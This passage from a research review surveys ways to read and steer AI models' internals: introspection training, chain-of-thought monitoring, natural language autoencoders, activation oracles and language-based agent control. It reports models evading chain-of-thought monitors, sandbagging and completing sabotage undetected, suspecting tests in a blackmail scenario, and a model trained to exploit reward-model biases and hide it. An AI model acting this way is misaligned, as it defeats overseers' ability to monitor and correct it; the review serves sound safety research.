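| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 9% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. Training evidently helps, and it helps more when the explainer is a copy of the model it explains. Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*.

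In their tests on activation patterns, two closely related Llama models described Llama-3.1-8B's patterns about as well as it did itself, while Qwen3-8B did worse. This suggests a less dramatic name for the advantage, since it seems to depend on having similar activations, which close relatives also have.

Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining the target as it was before training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied the trained model itself. They recorded how Qwen3-8B responded to hints, trained it to describe those responses, and added a penalty to keep its answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still shifted a little, so some of the descriptions it was trained on no longer applied to it.

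When its old and new behaviour called for different descriptions, the model surprisingly gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, rather than the outdated one. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on how the prompt framed a story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

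Guo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one position at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the description. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the description depend on much of the same computation, which is better evidence of faithfulness than correct predictions alone. The researchers think the effect requires the descriptions used in training to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour, but one of their experiments, which varied the speed of training, suggests that this is not the full explanation.

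These experiments mostly involve a planted hint or an assigned role, so the model knows what it is being asked about. Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider range of behaviours. Their system finds something odd in a model's responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and records which edits change the behaviour. The model then learns to answer yes or no to questions such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed its description. The two models they trained improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, none of which had appeared in training. They ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. (Giving Opus tools that read the target's activations, including separate models trained for that purpose, didn't help it.)

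Training a model to write an open-ended explanation, which is what someone who asks "why?" wants, had mixed results. A large model improved from 59% to 68% at saying when a hint had influenced it, while a small one didn't improve. On the wider range of behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

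Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access either. They trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found a gap of 25 points with nearly the same two models. The difference may lie in the task. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what it would answer without a hint by, in effect, answering the question again, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's answers one by one. This advantage doesn't require access to how the model reached its original answer. It disappears when the task is renaming a parameter in a long program, which is harder to replay.

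### Monitoring written reasoning in 2026

Developers already use agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, to supervise them, and METR used it in its account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that such monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

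Most of these results come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought, and concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

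Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were worried mainly about the precedent, not necessarily Astra itself, because other companies could extend the technique until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

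## Reading an explanation out of a model's internal activity

A language model's activations determine what it does next, even when it stops writing out its reasoning. Several research groups have therefore trained a second model to turn these activations into sentences. The agent then doesn't have to describe itself, but the second model, like the agent, can make up false explanations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. Anthropic published the paper in May 2026, after using the method in safety checks on two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

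### From activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two models that both start as copies of the target, the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation from the target and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* has to reproduce the original activation from that description alone. Neither model is given the text that the target was processing.

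A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description and contains one placeholder token, whose numbers the researchers replace with the activation. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final calculation turns its output into a reconstruction.

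Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ a description of it. The two models train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ the reconstructor. This is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained*:

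$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If always outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15 (invented figures), the FVE is 0.7.

Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
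2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and its reward for each is $-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions, with the original activations as the right answers. The final FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why the text doesn't have to be true

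The loss compares one activation with another, and nothing in the formula requires the text passed between the two models to be true, readable or even in English. A private code would work just as well, as would a copy of the passage the target had read. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbaliser together prevent this.

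To test for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured the FVE again. A code that depended on exact wording or order should stop working when the text is paraphrased, reshuffled or translated into French. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

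This is good evidence against a code in the wording. But a French translation would preserve a false claim, so the evidence doesn't rule out a looser kind of code, in which the false claim helps the reconstructor because of its associations.

The concern that descriptions copy the source text is harder to dismiss. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions. A description can therefore score well largely by conveying what the target model has just read, which the researchers already know.

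The warm start also affects how an NLA's descriptions read. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions may therefore sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because they started as another model's guesses about such thoughts. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction accuracy but differently plausible explanations, which suggests that reconstruction alone doesn't determine what the text will claim.

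### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose on all five tasks during training, but sometimes only slightly. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of that ability came from the warm start. A language model given the original text would probably do well on every task, and the researchers use the scores only to compare NLAs.

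Lek and colleagues independently tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model, which saw only the descriptions, answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The researchers also retrained three NLAs and compared descriptions of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Training made it easier to tell such pairs apart from their descriptions, so the descriptions contain more than the general topic.

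Auditors mostly want information that a model's output doesn't contain. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to predict the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, its predictions were more accurate when it was given an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with only the text, so a stronger model could infer the information without the descriptions. Still, Qwen's activations contained information that was missing from its answers when it was prompted with the text.

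NLA descriptions have been less successful at revealing reasoning. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had models solve maths problems without writing any steps, then looked for the missing steps in the descriptions. Their answer for the open models was "possibly, but definitely not reliably". More training may not fix this. In Bazzani and Mossing's maths test, descriptions mentioned a plausible method more often early in training, then less often as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving.

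### A Russian reply to an English question

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the mention of vodka doesn't seem to have been the cause. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

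Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in descriptions of five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply began, while other foreign languages rarely appeared. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose real language wasn't English. This suggested a fault in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

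This is the most convincing of their case studies because they used the NLA to find something they could check without it. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test the cause more directly. The case also illustrates an advantage of descriptions produced without a question. A researcher would be unlikely to ask whether the model believed the user was secretly Russian, and a model that answers questions might have answered yes just because the question suggested it.

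### Whether a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model knows that it is being tested, and a model can suspect this without writing it down. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. It doesn't blackmail him in one run, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But the NLA's descriptions include the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

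Because nobody can directly check what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's reading changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted a transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of them.

- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts were "aware" on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, two were "aware", and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26% for a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% for ordinary users' conversations.
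- **Altered activations.** Pushing the model's activations towards its representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it.
- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting prompts to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

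These results make it likely that the descriptions track something like suspicion, but the percentages are much less informative. A transcript counts as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even if only one description in a thousand did so wrongly, about 5% of transcripts would be marked "aware" by mistake. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, and even descriptions taken right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

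It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the model might lie or work out the answer only when asked. A verbaliser is given a single activation, so it has less material from which to work out an answer after the fact.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted secret. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model had learned about these biases and was acting on them.

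Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into separate features. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found a mention of "known reward model biases".

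The comparison is encouraging, but several details limit it:

- The NLA started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its own weights already contained the invented study. Auditors of a real model would normally start the same way, but a verbaliser that knows the secret may draw on its own memory as well as on the activation.
- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located the relevant representation. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors of a real model wouldn't know where to look.
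- The researchers changed an existing marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which it had undervalued. That seems fair, but it helps NLAs more than a search of the training data.
- When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit.

NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agents found, either. They mainly helped the agents connect those behaviours to one cause.

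*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, warns that if a developer who relied on such audits trained a model until its descriptions looked harmless, the descriptions would become less useful for auditing, because the model would learn to satisfy the reader.

### Confabulation

Lek and colleagues quote a passage stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description of the activation is correct that the passage mentions a person's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

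Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions of a model's internal activity into claims and check each claim against the source text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, a description for a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

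Lek and colleagues measured how often the claims in Anthropic's released NLAs lacked support:

| Target model | Classification questions answered from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Some of these claims may be true. A correct statement about what the model expects to come next might count as unsupported because the source text stops before that point. Still, if a reader took a random sentence from one of these descriptions as fact, the text usually wouldn't support it.

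Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas in Lek and colleagues' reruns the rate of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. Both results could be right, because the two groups studied different models and counted different things. Neither group found a decrease, which one might expect if better reconstruction meant more accurate text.

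Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. But checking for repetition can't reveal an error that the verbaliser makes every time, such as one that comes from its warm start.

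Another way to check a claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also had a larger effect than deleting unrelated false claims. Presumably, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history, so the verbaliser earns reward for it.

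*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between identifying the right activation and describing it accurately. In each of 40 conversations, a monitoring model scored the true account of an activation against eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64%, where chance is 50%. Descriptions can therefore be very good at identifying an activation but poor at showing which account of it is true, a distinction also made in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

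Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that, for a given description $z$, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, which is real information. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by saying it.

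Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" is now useful because it rules out a vertical activation that the noisy copy might suggest. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with less growth in confabulation and fewer writing faults. It still doesn't check claims against the text, so it can reward false ones.

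Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. When a language model scored the claims throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one wrote of a "likely university setting". Scoring claims only during a short final stage of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness. But claims about the model's inner state receive no credit or penalty, because nobody can check them. An auditor may trust those claims more once the checkable ones are accurate, even though the training did nothing directly to improve them.

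### Questions with known answers

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers a person's question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds, all with known answers:

| Training task | Example question |
|---|---|
| Instructions the target has received | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? |
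| Nearby text | What were the previous ten tokens? |

During training, the oracle had to answer from activations without seeing the text they came from. This training takes little compute. For Qwen3-8B it took ten hours on one high-end processor, whereas reinforcement learning for one of Anthropic's larger open-model NLAs took a day and a half on 16 such processors.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. One model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Nothing in the oracle's training resembled these tasks. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, the oracle did worse than the best method that doesn't read the model's internals, which is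 to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is...".

The question itself can mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers argue that an NLA's errors are easier to recognise because it isn't given a question to build a false answer around.

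*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests in which an oracle had to predict whether a model was about to answer A or B. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politically censored topics, the oracle answered more readily without activations than with them, so some apparent readings may come from the oracle's own knowledge. But it was better than an ordinary language model at recovering the tokens just before a given point (overlap scores of 0.45 against 0.20), which suggests that it gets some information from the activations.

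Neither method seems to identify causes. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder failed to help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edited prompts. The tools sometimes helped Opus and sometimes misled it, and the effects cancelled out. The NLA's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

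Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used an NLA to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. None of their improvements helped with this, and they suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### Assistants trained to explain models

If reconstruction rewards the wrong thing, researchers could choose a different task. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposes training assistants on tasks that they can do well only by learning about a network's internals. An assistant might predict what happens when someone alters the network, or find which parts to switch off to stop a behaviour. Researchers can measure the results, so nobody needs to know the right explanation in advance.

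Steinhardt presents this as a middle way between two approaches to interpretability. Some researchers want to understand networks completely from the bottom up, which he thinks may be impossible. Others focus on practical safety tasks, and he thinks they pay too little attention to how a network builds complicated computations out of simpler ones. A trained assistant could learn this structure itself, and should improve with more data and computing power.

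It is hard to get what the assistant has learned into a form that people can use. Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, in which an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder then predicts the model's behaviour and answers questions using only that list, so a person can inspect all the information the decoder receives about the activations.

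The list makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that the answer is faithful. The decoder is a language model with general knowledge, so it can fill gaps in the list with plausible guesses, just as a verbaliser can. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, or for improving people's performance on a task.

### What a model can put into words

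These methods all assume that what matters in an activation can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested how much of an activation a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They did this by measuring how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, and averaging over a thousand prompts:

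$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. The averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to mention, not just those it happens to mention in one context. The part of an activation that consists of a few such directions (usually no more than 25) is its *J-space* component. It never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

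This small part strongly affects what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was in its J-space just before it answered "soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's full representations of various concepts into a J-space component, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders.

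The model can also use information without having it ready to report. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" didn't appear in its J-space. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Anthropic reports that a model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently and recall simple facts, but loses its more complex reasoning.

An NLA isn't limited to the J-space, because its verbaliser has learned to read activations in ways that the target hasn't. It could in principle describe the tense of a passage even if the target had no word ready for it. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description includes what is in the J-space, because the J-space is so small. If at most a tenth of an activation's variance is ready for the model to report, an NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle miss all of it, since a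 fifth of the variance is still unexplained. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and measured variance differently.) That small part may be what an auditor needs when looking for an unspoken plan.

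## Changing the agent by editing or instructing in words

If the word "rabbit" in a description of an activation corresponds to something the model uses, then changing it to "mouse" and turning the edited description back into an activation should change what the model writes. Words can also affect an agent as rules it learns under during training or as commands it receives afterwards. *Steering* means changing an agent's behaviour while it runs, by an instruction or by altering its activations. Learning under a rule changes the policy itself.

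### Rules that shape learning

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, have a language model write rules from an agent's experience, then train the agent under those rules:

1. The agent acts on its current policy and records its episodes and their rewards.
2. A language model receives the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule that separates them, such as "go south on red cells".
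3. The agent learns a new policy under that rule, and the loop starts again.

If the agent is itself a language model, the third step just adds the rule to its prompt. Other agents in the study use *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of the reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The rule then affects how the agent updates the table:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_{t+1} + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a\left[Q(s_{t+1},a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathcal L}(a \mid s_{t+1})\right].$$

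Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. $\pi_{\mathcal L}$ is the probability that a language model gives each action when its prompt contains the rule and the state, and $\lambda$ sets the rule's weight. (The paper prints $s_t$ in the last term, but the agent chooses $a_{t+1}$ in the next state, so $s_{t+1}$ is presumably correct.)

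In an invented example, a robot in a red cell expects a reward of 0.50 from going north and 0.45 from going south, and the language model gives these moves probabilities of 10% and 70%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, north scores $0.50 + 0.25\ln 0.1 = -0.08$ and south scores $0.45 + 0.25\ln 0.7 = 0.36$, so the update assumes that the robot goes south. North would score higher only if its expected reward were about 0.49 above south's. The rule therefore determines the move when the expected rewards are close, but enough experience can outweigh it.

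Srivastava and colleagues tried the method on five tasks:

| Task | What learns under the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number game | A listener that picks balls from a partner's messages | It settled on the code that people prefer |
| Maze | An agent that looks for the exit | It was no faster on the first maze, but faster on a new one with the same colour cues |
| Shapes | A speaker that describes drawings | A listener rebuilt the drawings more accurately |
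| Birds | A speaker that describes photographs | An image generator matched the photographs better |
| Paper bag | A robot arm that chooses where to grip | It found a good grip sooner and adapted better to a new bag |

In the number game, the speaker can see which two of five balls are blue but can only send numbers to the listener. Any one-to-one code would work, but people prefer the obvious one, where "3" means ball 3. The language model's first rule was to choose ball 4 whenever the number was 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the fifth round, its rule was to choose the same number as the speaker. After 6,000 episodes, the listener's policy had a similarity of 0.97 to the obvious code, where 1 is a perfect match. With deliberately corrupted rules, the similarity was 0.65.

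When the researchers gave the speaker a scrambled code, the rules came to list scrambled pairs, and the listener learned faster than one with a fixed instruction to copy the speaker's number. This shows that the language model wasn't just giving the obvious answer.

In the maze, a red cell means that the best move is south, and a blue cell means north and then east. All the final rules included the red cue and 60% included the blue one. But when a language model followed these rules without Q-learning, it never solved the maze in the time allowed. The rules are short because they leave out most of what the agent has learned, which is the best move in each uncoloured cell.

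The maze agent observes its position but not colour. When the language model first writes "go south on red cells", the rule may fit the agent's successful runs perfectly, but it can't be the reason for them. After the agent trains under the rule, colour does influence its moves through the language model, so the explanation, which was unfaithful at first, becomes partly true.

### People who used the rules

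Three small studies tested whether the rules help people. In the first, 50 students had to get through a new maze. Students given a rule needed fewer steps than those given no help or a map of the best moves in a similar maze. Most of the arrows on the map didn't apply to the new maze, and students found it hard to pick out the ones that did.

In the second study, 20 online workers rebuilt drawings from written descriptions, and were faster and more accurate when the speaker had followed a rule. About a third of them still preferred the original descriptions, which left them more freedom. In the third study, 12 workers described photographs of birds, half of them with a rule. An image generator matched the birds' colours and species significantly better when it used the descriptions written with a rule, but it did not match the backgrounds significantly better.

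None of these people edited a rule and retrained an agent with it. The closest evidence is that corrupted rules slowed learning in both the number game and the maze, and that the fixed instruction to copy the speaker slowed it when the code was scrambled, although the listener did eventually learn the code. A person who edited a rule could probably speed up or slow down the agent's learning, but not control what it learns.

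Srivastava and colleagues argue that rules make a badly chosen reward easier to notice, since a person can read what the agent is learning to do. They also warn that people may trust a generated rule when they shouldn't, and suggest having a person check the rules where mistakes would be serious. Some rules are too vague to check, like one that advised conveying the mood of a bird photograph, "such as the serenity of a snowy day".

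### Commands at several levels of detail

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes a camera image and a written command and outputs a robot's movements. Its training data usually describe only whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot". If the robot doesn't recognise an object by name, rewording the task is unlikely to help.

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on more detailed commands. They used other models to track the objects and the robot's gripper in existing recordings and to write commands for each stage, which turned 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. They didn't need new recordings because a robot that has learned to wipe a table with the towel on the left has already practised moving left.

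To find out which commands work, they had a person watch the robot arm and issue new ones as needed. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so as not to drive the arm by remote control. In some trials they could use only one kind of command:

| Command | Example | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Task or subtask | "Put the carrot in the pot", "reach for the carrot" | Never the best, but reliable for familiar parts of a task |
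| Motion | "Move left" | Best for tasks about spatial relations, and the best single kind overall |
| Point or path | "Grasp the object at" a given point in the image | Best for unfamiliar objects |

When free to choose any of these or combine them, the person completed nearly 100% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues present this as an upper bound, because much of the success came from a human who could see what was going wrong. The results also come from only one type of robot arm.

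Pointing works for unfamiliar objects because the robot can often grasp a thing that it can't name. Motion commands work by selecting among movements the robot learned in training. When the command is "move left", for example, the arm tends to move left towards an object rather than simply keep going left. A person therefore has to try a phrase to learn what it does.

A language model that sees images can also take the person's role. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 the history of images and commands and let it choose both the kind of command and its content. In one run, the robot kept confusing a hammer with a toy vegetable. Gemini generated a command to move right and up to the hammer's handle, which would first move the robot clear of the vegetable. A version that could only name subtasks also detected such errors, but it could do little except repeat "reach for the hammer" and made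 less progress overall.

In another experiment, they trained a smaller model to issue the commands, using data that included a reason for each command. Gemini had generated these reasons afterwards from the recordings, so they weren't a record of why anybody had moved the arm that way. The model still did better with them than without them.

### Describing an outcome before accepting it

Words can also help an agent decide which of its own plans to reject. Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026), in *Describe-Then-Act*, built a system for this called DILLO. It works alongside a robot's policy:

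1. The policy proposes five short sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, DILLO takes in the policy's activations and the proposed actions, describes what will probably happen, and gives a verdict of "positive" or "negative".
3. The robot carries out a sequence with a positive verdict. If there isn't one, it carries out one of the five anyway.

DILLO learned from a larger model that had access to what had happened in a simulator. DILLO itself receives no images, so the smaller of its two versions adds only about a quarter of a second to each decision. An earlier method that predicts future scenes takes 3.7 seconds.

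The descriptions cover what an action will do, such as move the gripper away from the drawer, but not why the policy proposed it. DILLO can make a bad action less likely but can't rule it out, because of the fallback in the third step.

Pappa and colleagues report an average gain in success of 9.3 percentage points. That average uses the better of the two versions on each set of tasks and leaves out LIBERO-90, the one set where neither version helped. The gain is 7.0 points when only the larger version is used and all eight sets are included. Some of the tests were small. On a football task, the rise from 65% to 80% was three more successes in 20 attempts.

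Rejecting more plans can lower success. On LIBERO-90, moderate filtering raised success by 1.7 points, but heavier filtering lowered it by 4.4 points because DILLO rejected too many workable plans.

To find out whether the description matters, Pappa and colleagues trained versions that give only the verdict. These are average success rates over five sets of simulated tasks:

| Version | Smaller DILLO | Larger DILLO |
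|---|---|---|
| Full training, description and verdict | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| Verdict only | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Description and verdict, without the early stages of training | 71.6% | 73.5% |

Without DILLO, the policy succeeded 74.7% of the time. Removing the description therefore eliminated nearly all of the smaller version's gain and made the larger version perform worse than the policy alone. A simple classifier that gave verdicts from the same activations and actions didn't help either, with a success rate of 74.2%.

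The versions in the last row also wrote descriptions, but they did worse than no DILLO at all. They missed the early training stages that teach DILLO to connect activations with the larger model's descriptions. So the benefit may come from learning to describe outcomes rather than from writing a description before each verdict. One could test this by replacing a fully trained DILLO's description with one of a different action. If the verdict stayed the same, the description would have little influence on it, however accurate the description was. Pappa and colleagues say only that descriptions are a useful training signal and that their results don't show language to be necessary.

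### Editing the description of an activation

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to an activation to push a model's behaviour in some direction. They can make one by running the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the vectors for their experiments on suspicion this way, using one prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and a matching prompt without it.

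A natural language autoencoder makes it possible to edit a description instead of writing a pair of prompts. The verbaliser describes an activation $h$ in a text, $z_{\text{orig}}$, and a person edits this to get $z_{\text{edit}}$. The reconstructor, $AR$, turns both texts into activations, and the difference between them gives the direction of the edit:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edit}}) - AR(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

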